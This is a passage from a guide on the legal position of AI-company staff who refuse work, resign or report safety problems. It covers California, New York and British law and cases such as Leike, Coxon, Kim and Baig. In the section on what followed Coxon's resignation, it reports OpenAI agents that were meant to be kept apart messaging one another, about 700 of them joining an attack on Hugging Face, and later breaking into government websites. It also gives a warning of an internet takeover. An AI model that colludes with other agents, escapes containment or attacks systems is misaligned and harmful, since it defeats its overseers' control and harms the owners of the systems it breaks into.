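Norms that depend on goodwill can change quickly. The researchers OpenAI dismissed wrote that they could once "disagree openly" and now feared that employees did not know where they stood (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public. Securities law restricts how a company promotes itself before such a sale, so its lawyers may tell everyone to stop posting. Those rules mainly target hype that might help sell shares, so they are a poor reason to silence an employee who criticises the company in her own name.

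Before posting criticism of the company, an employee can ask whether she needs approval, who gives it and whether the same rule applies to praise. If her colleagues can announce successes without approval but she needs it to describe a failure, the company is controlling opinions as well as protecting information.

### Whether staff pressure changes what companies do

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, thinks it does. He argues that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that executives fear losing staff who decide they are working for "the bad guys". The fear is reasonable, since Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers.

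Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a further donation of $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers had publicly criticised it. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an audit bill in California, and employees say they helped to bring this about. The company says the progress of its own technology drives its policy. People close to the companies add that executives were also reacting to public anger and to safety incidents. All of these probably contributed. The cancelled donation is the best evidence for staff influence, because the researchers had criticised the group that was to receive it.

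The clearest case of staff power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He soon returned. But these employees were defending their chief executive, and many had money at stake in a planned share sale. Several of the company's best-known safety advocates appear not to have signed (Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). Staff pressure is strongest when most employees want the same thing, and they may not agree about safety.

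It is hard to tell from a petition what a company's staff want, because signatories choose themselves. If 10% of staff sign a letter, the other 90% may disagree with it, be afraid to sign or never have read it. Trask's figures also include salespeople and recruiters, who may feel they know too little to sign. An anonymous survey of a random sample of researchers would measure opinion far better than another petition, and any of the companies could run one within a week.

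Some critics argue that a company benefits from the dissent it tolerates. An opinion column that OODA Loop summarised in 2024 called the researchers' alarm an advantage for OpenAI and Altman. Warnings that a product might end the world also make it sound powerful, and a company whose staff criticise it freely looks honest. Brundage said he left the industry partly because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from inside it.

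This objection is fairly strong for the petition, since the companies gave up nothing by endorsing it, but weak for the criticism of the group Brockman was funding, which went against the political plans of OpenAI's president. A company's tolerance means more when the criticism is specific and harms the company's interests, and the critic still has her job a year later. Even an endorsement that requires no sacrifice can be useful, because employees can quote it the next time their company decides to speed up.

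## Refusing work or resigning on grounds of conscience

A company may still assign an employee to a project she has argued against. Suppose the researcher whose monitors did badly on a prototype is told to write in a public safety report that the company can monitor the new model reliably, and also to help train that model. She thinks both assignments are wrong, but California law treats them very differently.

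### Refusing to break the law

Section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, rule or regulation. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the researcher has a good argument for refusing to write the sentence about monitoring.

Refusing requires more proof than reporting, for which reasonable cause to suspect a violation is enough. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that an employee who refuses must show that the activity really would have broken the law. If a judge finds that her managers reasonably trusted the colleagues who disagreed with her, SB 53's good-faith exemption makes the sentence legal, and this section does not protect her refusal. She should therefore also tell her manager in writing that she suspects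 a violation, because that report needs only reasonable cause to be protected.

Training the model breaks no law, so California law probably does not protect the researcher if she refuses to do it. The closest precedent is a New Jersey case. Grace Pierce, a physician at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to developing a liquid medicine for infants and others because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project and she resigned. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court ruled against her. It said that a professional code of ethics can sometimes justify a refusal but personal morals cannot. Its decision rested partly on the fact that the company could not test the drug on people without the government's permission, so no patient was yet in danger. The researcher's case is weaker than Pierce's because AI research has no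 binding professional code.

She would be better protected in New York, where Labor Law 740 covers employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the activity is legal. Britain protects workers who take appropriate steps against a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that this could cover a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. But a model that has not been built is not an imminent danger in that sense.

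US labour law can protect employees who join a full walkout over working conditions. But the National Labor Relations Board has long held that it does not protect a partial strike, in which employees stay at work and together refuse some of their tasks.

### Religious and philosophical objections

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires employers to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless this would cause undue hardship. For decades courts let employers refuse if the burden was more than trivial. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the case of a Christian postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court held unanimously that an employer must instead show a burden that is substantial in the context of its whole business. A frontier company with thousands of engineers would struggle to show this if one Quaker asked to move off a weapons project, though it might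 succeed if she were the only person who could do the work.

The law counts some secular moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them with the strength of traditional religious views, but it excludes political opinions and factual predictions. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), a hospital worker refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might do more harm than good. A federal appeals court held that this belief was medical rather than religious. A court would probably treat the researcher's objection similarly because it rests on a forecast about a model. The pacifist's claim is stronger because no test result could change her mind.

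British law goes further by protecting philosophical beliefs as well as religion. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, said it had made him redundant because of his convictions about climate change. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that such a belief can qualify if

- the person genuinely holds it;
- it is a belief, and not an opinion based on the present state of information;
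- it concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life;
- it is cogent, serious and important;
- it is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with other people's dignity and rights.

The belief that it is wrong to build a mind that people cannot control might qualify for protection, but "This model will be impossible to control" looks more like an opinion based on present information. That distinction is not clear-cut, because Nicholson's belief also drew on science. Holding a protected belief does not automatically give someone the right to refuse work. An employer can defend a requirement to do the work as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Islington council in London won on this ground against a registrar who would not conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples.

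### Conscience clauses in medicine

Medical staff have a more direct right to refuse. Except in a medical emergency, California's Health and Safety Code lets employees refuse to participate directly in an abortion if they have filed a written statement of their moral, ethical or religious objection, and it bars employers from penalising them for refusing. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets staff refuse to participate unless a patient's life or health is in grave danger. The federal Church Amendments of 1973 cover many institutions that receive federal health funds, but in 2010 an appeals court held that a nurse could not sue under them herself and had to rely on the government to enforce them.

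Written notice would carry over easily to AI, and so would the exception for emergencies. An engineer should not be able to walk away while someone is stealing a model's weights. Participation is harder to define. In 2014 Britain's Supreme Court ruled against two Catholic midwives in Glasgow who objected to supervising staff involved in abortions, because the Act's right to refuse covers only hands-on work. By that standard, an engineer who adapts a model to choose targets would qualify, but one who trained the underlying general model probably would not. A clause for AI would have to name the tasks it covers, such as work on autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or models that the company cannot monitor.

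When someone refuses work, others have to bear the burden. If an engineer on $500,000 a year needs three months to become useful on another team, the company loses up to about $125,000 of work, which a frontier company can afford and a ten-person start-up may not. If three people on a team of 20 refuse, the other 17 must each do about 18% more. In medicine, refusals may also affect patients. More than 60% of gynaecologists in Italy refuse to perform abortions, and women in some areas have to travel for one. Refusals at an AI company could put the public at risk, because if every worried engineer withdrew from a dangerous project, it would be left to those who saw no cause for concern.

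An employee could also abuse the right by using "conscience" to escape dull work or to stop a project she had failed to stop by argument. Companies could limit this by requiring notice before assignment wherever possible, letting managers choose the replacement work, and giving the objector no power over what her colleagues do. Someone who joined a team knowing that it built weapons should not be able to object to weapons a month later, unless the work had changed. An engineer can offer most of these terms without a clause:

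> I can't adapt the model to select targets, because I believe it is wrong to help choose whom to kill. I will hand over my notes by Friday and take any other assignment at my level. I am not asking to delay the project or to decide who takes my place.

### Military work

Most public refusals in the industry have concerned military work. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In a strict case of conscientious refusal that same year, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. Google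 removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

Staff had much less success with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On April 16, 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 within a week. The company said all of them had taken part in disruption, while the organisers said some had only been standing nearby. Google kept the contract. The protesters' legal position was weak because the Supreme Court held in 1939 that an employer may dismiss workers who occupy its property, even in a real labour dispute.

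Microsoft also dismissed protesters, but it later stopped some of the work they objected to. In April 2025 two engineers lost their jobs after interrupting its 50th-anniversary celebrations to protest against its work for the Israeli military. In August the company dismissed four more employees after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian and other outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Smith credited the reporting, which drew on leaked company documents. The protests had kept attention on the issue, but the evidence about the unit probably mattered more. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

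About 300 London staff at Google DeepMind sought to join the Communication Workers Union in spring 2025, partly because Google had dropped its weapons pledge. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. More than 300 Google employees and 60 from OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement almost at once, saying it contained such limits, and tightened the wording on surveillance after criticism. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. In April about 600 Google staff asked the company to refuse classified military work, but it reportedly signed a classified contract within days. DeepMind staff sought union recognition in May, and their demands included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds,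 which Google does not appear to have granted.

The Maven contract was small, reportedly worth $15 million or less at first, and the objectors included engineers Google badly wanted to keep. Later contracts were larger, and competitors were ready to take them. The known dismissals mostly followed disruption, not a quiet refusal to do a task. Managers may usually move quiet objectors to other work, or they may dismiss them without outsiders ever hearing about it.

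### Jan Leike leaves OpenAI

An employee who cannot refuse a project can resign and explain why. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on May 17 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He urged the staff who remained to change the company's culture.

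Leike also revealed that his team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power that AI research needs. This was inside information, but it would not have helped a competitor build anything. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, so outsiders could compare Leike's statement with that pledge.

OpenAI dissolved the team the day he gave his reasons. On May 28 its board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the committee's four leaders, and IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) reported criticism that the committee was filled with insiders. John Schulman, a technical expert on the committee, had left the company by late August, along with several other researchers listed by Fortune (2024). In September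 OpenAI turned the committee into a board oversight body without Altman.

It is hard to say how much of this Leike caused. Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements on the same day as his posts, so the company had two scandals to respond to. It was also starting to train its next frontier model, which may have been reason enough for a review. The end of his team is easier to trace to the resignations. His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had left days earlier, and Lawfare notes that the team disappeared almost as soon as both had left.

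### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon was much less prominent. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood it, he said, but were racing because they trusted nobody else to get there first. NDTV quotes him as calling this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

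He revealed no document, test result or broken promise. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He rejects the label "whistleblower" in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times, because he had only said in public what researchers say in private. His posts still reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

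Support from Anthropic staff and the equity he gave up made Coxon easier to believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct" and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. If his pay was near the median that Ganz and Koch cite, waiting would have brought him shares worth roughly $120,000–160,000 when granted, and perhaps far more after the company's planned stock market listing. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry.

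### What followed, and what caused it

The industry had changed its public position within three weeks. The sequence of events below comes mostly from Nolan and from *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known reasons or background |
|---|---|---|
| August 26 | METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's agents had attacked the company in July |
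| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a model significantly more powerful than Astra | Competition, presumably |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns | He cited the race and the difficulty of monitoring models |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slowdown, and Altman agrees | Amodei cited faster AI progress and the breach |
| September 25 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Its agents had got into US government websites |
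| September 28 | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns about the model |

METR's report came first, followed by Coxon's resignation and then the slowdown pledges. In the report, Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Coxon called the report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to Hindustan Times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei linked to the same report and warned that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. The breach and the report therefore help explain both the resignation and the essay. Coxon also wrote that the attack had made agreements between American companies more workable, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

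Amodei did not mention Coxon in the essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the discussion there may well have begun before September 8. Executives have reason to play down a departing employee's influence. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the Pacing the Frontier petition in July, and what OpenAI's agents had just done is an obvious explanation for the pause on September 25.

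Still, METR's report had been public for 13 days without prompting any such pledge, and OpenAI had started a larger training run two days after it appeared. Coxon got television presenters to ask chief executives about a long technical document. On CNN, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though he took the resignation as criticism of the industry and not of Anthropic (Mint's *'World has to work together...'*). Coxon probably hastened the pledges and made them harder to abandon, but the breach was the main reason for them.

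The pledges were also weaker than what he wanted. He had suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that the only step Anthropic took alone was to let outsiders check its work, and that any actual slowdown depended on other companies and governments. Critics in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* argue that the company was meanwhile buying vast amounts of computing power and using it to speed up AI research. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

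### Leaving or staying to argue

Hubinger told the public more about the state of Anthropic's safety work than Coxon did, and he kept his job. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads the two men as disagreeing about whether fear of a worse competitor is a good enough reason to go on. But Hubinger's post depended on his employer's tolerance. At OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also stayed to argue, and the company dismissed them within a month of Coxon's resignation, though it denies that their views were the reason.

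What a resignation achieves depends largely on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he at least stopped contributing to what he feared, even if Anthropic could soon replace him. A safety researcher who leaves deprives the company of work she thinks it needs more of. Hirschman's warning that the best critics are the first to leave an organisation applies most strongly to her, and the end of Leike's team is a good example. She can limit the loss by moving somewhere her skills remain useful. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026, and METR soon gained the right to put its own staff inside Anthropic.

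A resignation also works only once. Coxon resigned when a documented accident had already given people a reason to listen, and most resignations will get far less attention. Someone with a specific complaint needs less luck. Leike's claim about computing power gave reporters something to investigate, and within days people familiar with the team told them that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%.

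The researcher with the failing monitors should therefore ask for other work, in writing, before she resigns. If the company says no, it may be better to refuse the assignment and let her managers decide what to do. Someone who resigns in California can usually claim wrongful dismissal only if conditions were so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to leave. If the company dismisses her for refusing to write a misleading sentence, she has a much simpler case. If she objects only to training the model, she probably has no case whether she resigns or is dismissed, and can choose a resignation date that suits her savings, her visa and the decision she hopes to influence.

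## Proving retaliation

A company rarely admits that it dismissed someone for speaking up. It usually gives another reason, such as poor performance or a breach of its confidentiality rules, and the worker has to show that her report also contributed to the dismissal. Whether she succeeds depends on her evidence and on which test the court uses.

### What the worker has to show

To prove retaliation, a worker must first show that she did something the law protects, such as reporting a suspected violation to a recipient the law names. If she complained only that a plan was reckless, the court can end the case without considering why she lost her job.

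Someone involved in the decision must also have known or suspected that the employee made a protected report. A senior vice president at Salesforce lost on this point in April 2026. He said the company dismissed him for objecting to its plan to advertise "real-time" abilities that were not ready. Berkman (2026) reports in *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* that the judge thought the executive reasonably believed the claims could mislead shareholders. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), he had written about project timelines, which was not enough to alert Salesforce that he was blowing the whistle.

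Courts do not always require a complaint to name the violation explicitly. The same month, a federal court in California refused to end the case of a production engineer who admitted that he had never explicitly reported fraud and whose complaints were largely technical (National Law Review's *SOX Whistleblower Claim Survives Summary Judgment Despite No Explicit Allegation of Fraud* (2026) describes the ruling). Still, an AI engineer can avoid this dispute by adding a sentence to his memo, such as "I think this breaks our published framework and SB 53," to make clear that he is reporting a possible violation and not just a scheduling problem.

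An anonymous report makes it harder to prove that the company knew who wrote it, and a company that did not know can hardly have dismissed the writer for it.

Next the worker must show harm. Dismissal, demotion and suspension all count, and a bad review can count if it costs her pay or equity. A manager's coldness usually does not count. Sometimes the two sides dispute whether the worker was dismissed, as when the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020.

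Finally, a worker must show that her report led to the harm, and timing often helps. Since 2024, Section 98.6 of California's Labor Code has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reports under Section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a lawful reason.

### Two tests for mixed reasons

Companies often have more than one reason for a dismissal, and the two main tests treat this situation differently.

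The older test comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a race discrimination case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1973. The worker first makes a basic case that she engaged in protected activity, that she suffered harm and that the two are linked. The employer then offers evidence of a legitimate reason for its action. The worker must then prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning that it hides the real one.

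Under the contributing-factor test, a whistleblower only has to show that her report was more likely than not one of the reasons her employer acted against her. The employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. AALRR's *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* describes this standard as a high probability, not just a likelihood. Claims under Section 1102.5, SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley all use this test.

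California courts disagreed about how to prove retaliation under Section 1102.5 until the case of Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for the manufacturer PPG. Lawson said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade so that a retailer would have to sell it at a discount. He complained twice to an anonymous ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG eventually stopped the practice but kept the supervisor in charge of Lawson, and some months later fired Lawson on the recommendation of the supervisor and another manager. Lawson had missed sales targets and scored badly in evaluations. A federal judge applied *McDonnell Douglas* and rejected his claim because he could not show that PPG was using these failings as a pretext.

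In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court held that *McDonnell Douglas* is the wrong test for the state's whistleblower retaliation claims. A worker can win even if the employer's stated reason is genuine, as long as retaliation was another reason. *McDonnell Douglas* fits such cases badly because courts use it to find a single true reason for the employer's action.

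The US Supreme Court read Sarbanes-Oxley in a similar way two years later in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (Justia, 2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, told his supervisor that leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, then recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him. The Court held unanimously that Murray had to show that his complaint contributed to his dismissal, but not that UBS bore him any ill will.

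Murray still lost his jury award in February 2025, when an appeals court in New York ruled that a contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025). The trial judge had told jurors that it was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. UBS had argued that, under the judge's wording, jurors might find that whistleblowing tends to get people dismissed without deciding whether it had got Murray dismissed (*Murray v UBS Securities Appendix* (2025)).

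The distinction is sensible, but Murray argued that the ruling would stop whistleblowers from relying on evidence such as close timing, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). He probably overstated this, since jurors can still infer an actual cause from timing. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in November 2025 (Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025)). The California Supreme Court had quoted the looser wording with approval in *Lawson*, so retaliation may be slightly easier to prove in California.

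Courts still use *McDonnell Douglas* for most discrimination claims and often for claims under New York's Labor Law 740. Labor Law 740 protects warnings about a much wider range of dangers than SB 53 does, but a worker may find it harder to prove under the New York law why her employer dismissed her.

### One dismissal under both tests

Suppose the engineer whose company skipped a promised biological-weapons test works in California, and events unfold like this:

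- **June 3:** The company releases the model.
- **June 8:** He emails his manager that skipping the test broke SB 53.
- **June 9:** The manager forwards the email to a director and adds, "He is becoming a problem."
- **July 6:** The engineer posts a link to a confidential test plan in a chat channel that includes contractors who are not allowed to see it. He deletes it within an hour.
- **July 20:** The director dismisses him for breaking the information rules.

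That spring, two colleagues had made the same mistake and received warnings.

| Stage | *McDonnell Douglas* | Contributing factor |
|---|---|---|
| What he shows first | He reported a violation, lost his job six weeks later and can plausibly link the two | His email was more likely than not one of the reasons, which the manager's note and the timing support |
| What the company must do | Give evidence of a lawful reason, and the link he posted is enough | Prove to a high probability that it would have dismissed him for the link alone |
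| What he must do next | Prove that the link was not the real reason | Answer the company's evidence, without having to prove a pretext |
| Likely result | Uncertain | He probably wins |

Suppose jurors conclude that the email played some part, but that there is a 60% chance the director would have dismissed him for the link anyway. He wins under the contributing-factor test, because 60% is not a high probability. He would probably lose under *McDonnell Douglas*, because jurors who think the link was reason enough are unlikely to call it a pretext.

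If the company had dismissed both colleagues for the same mistake, it would probably win under either test.

### Evidence, and the danger of taking documents

The two warnings are among the engineer's best evidence, but the company holds the records. He can write down which colleagues made the same mistake, roughly when, and what happened to them. He should also keep a list of his earlier reviews, because it is suspicious when good reviews turn bad only after an employee makes a report. The manager's note matters even more, though he may not learn of it until his lawyer obtains the company's messages in court.

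Copying such material before leaving can ruin a good claim. If the engineer forwards the test plan to his private email, the company gains a much stronger lawful reason to dismiss him than a link he deleted within an hour. It may also sue him. Courts sometimes excuse employees who kept a few documents they came across in their ordinary work and needed for a report, but they are much less likely to excuse someone who searched other people's files or downloaded thousands of documents.

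Copying confidential documents can limit what an employee wins in court, even if the company discovers the copying only after dismissing her. Christine McKennon took home copies of confidential financial papers while working for a Nashville newspaper. After the newspaper dismissed her, she sued for age discrimination, and it learned about the copies only during the lawsuit. In 1995 the Supreme Court let her claim continue but held that someone in her position should generally not get her job back, and that her back pay should normally stop on the day the employer found out.

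Safer ways exist to get evidence. California gives current and former employees a right to see their personnel file, normally within 30 days of a written request. Secretly recording a meeting is a bad substitute, because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. The engineer could write:

> Please send me a copy of my personnel file, as section 1198.5 of the Labor Code allows. Please also tell me which document the company says I shared, with whom, and which rule it says this broke. I ask the company to preserve all messages about my June 8 report and about the decision to dismiss me.

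The company does not have to answer the second request, but if it later gives a different reason in court, its silence or an inconsistent reply will help him.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Kim joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024 and rose to lead work on its tools for research into post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of data. xAI dismissed him in September 2025. He sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California state court on June 9, 2026, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

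Kim says he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, such as stirring up discrimination and spreading weapons of mass destruction. He says his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's own instructions on safety testing. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim says Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and dismissed him shortly before he was due to present his safety findings. Ba left xAI in February 2026. Neither company had commented publicly when news of the suit broke, and no ruling has been reported.

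If Kim's account is right, the timing is strong evidence. Section 1102.5 also forbids punishing an employee because the employer believes he *may* disclose a violation, which could matter because Kim had not yet given his presentation. His main difficulty will probably be proving a protected act. SB 53 was not yet in force, and a prediction that a careless company will break the law is weaker than a report that it has done so. His most concrete allegation is that Ba misrepresented metrics to avoid an audit required by EU rules, but Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law. Kim will probably need to tie his complaints to particular American laws, such as those against discrimination. xAI could also argue that Ba had lost confidence in him for ordinary reasons, but it would then have to prove that he would have lost his job for those reasons alone.

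### Attaullah Baig and Meta

Baig led security work at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. He says his title was head of security, which Meta disputes. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*, describes Baig's allegation that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace. Baig says he reported this and other failures to WhatsApp's leaders in October 2022 and then faced two years of worsening reviews and sabotaged projects.

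A former WhatsApp security executive wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024, reported the company to the SEC that November, and told Zuckerberg so in December. Meta fired him in February 2025. Meta says it fired him for poor performance and accuses him of distorting the facts. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) also reports Meta's statement that the Labor Department dismissed his retaliation complaint. That decision does not bind the court, which considers a Sarbanes-Oxley claim afresh.

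The first obstacle in the suit against Meta by WhatsApp's former security head was whether his reports were legally protected. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit but let him try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules or the elements of fraud. Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, adds that his security reports did not relate to internal accounting controls. This should worry AI staff who plan to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, because a serious security failure is not automatically a fraud on investors.

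By September, Baig had fixed that part of his complaint well enough for some of his suit to survive (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then argued that he still had not shown the managers responsible knew about his protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On November 27, the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim because Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew or suspected he had made those reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

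Baig has not yet proved anything, since at this stage the judge assumes that his factual allegations are true. If he proves that his reports contributed to the dismissal, the case will probably depend on his performance reviews. Meta can point to bad reviews from well before he went to the SEC. He will answer that these began after he first complained, so they were part of the retaliation.

### The "adult mode" dismissal

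In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press reports that she lost her job within weeks of objecting to the launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. No court is known to have ruled on the dispute.

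The timing helps her case, but an honest company could also receive a complaint about an executive soon after she had opposed a product. The most useful facts would be when the colleague complained, who investigated and whether the investigators knew of her objections. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated other executives after similar findings. The company has a good reason not to publish most of this, because doing so would expose the colleague.

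She would also need a protected act, which might be a warning that children would get unlawful sexual material.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, and accusations of leaking

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

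In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material, and that this was normal at the company. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027–28. He also said the company told him that his security memo to the board was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

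If OpenAI did tell Aschenbrenner that his memo was a reason for his dismissal, he has direct evidence that it contributed. But a memo about weak defences against foreign spies does not necessarily report a violation of law, so he might fail to show that it was legally protected, even if a court believed his whole account. Izmailov's dismissal could help OpenAI if Izmailov had done much the same thing as Aschenbrenner but had not raised similar concerns.

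Outsiders can seldom judge a company's claim that a worker leaked a confidential document. The company holds the document and the access logs, and it can decline to describe them because they are confidential. The worker can deny the charge, but she may be unable to show that the document was harmless, because publishing it would be another breach. Rules about sharing information are also often so broad that many employees break them, which lets a company enforce them only against people it dislikes. But denying the charge or complaining about the rules doesn't show that a worker is innocent, because a real leaker would do the same.

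OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals raise the same problem. A lawsuit can uncover more evidence because a judge can examine confidential documents under seal and order the company to reveal how it treated other people who shared similar material.

### Deadlines

Severance talks do not normally stop the clock, so a dismissed worker should see a lawyer within days.

| Claim | Usual deadline |
|---|---|
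| British application to keep pay or the job until the hearing | 7 days after dismissal |
| British tribunal claim | Three months less a day, which a 2025 Act extends to six months once that change applies |
| Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to the Labor Department | 180 days |
| Charge with the National Labor Relations Board | Six months |
| Complaint to California's Labor Commissioner | One year |
| California claim for dismissal against public policy | Two years |
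| New York Labor Law 740 | Two years |
| Lawsuit under California's Section 1102.5 | Three years, but one year for the civil penalty |

If the Labor Department has not made a final decision by the end of a second 180-day period, Sarbanes-Oxley lets the worker move her claim to federal court, as Baig did.

### Legal costs

Murray won a verdict of $903,300, and the court also ordered UBS to pay $1.77 million towards his legal bills. He lost both when the appeals court threw out the verdict, about 13 years after UBS fired him.

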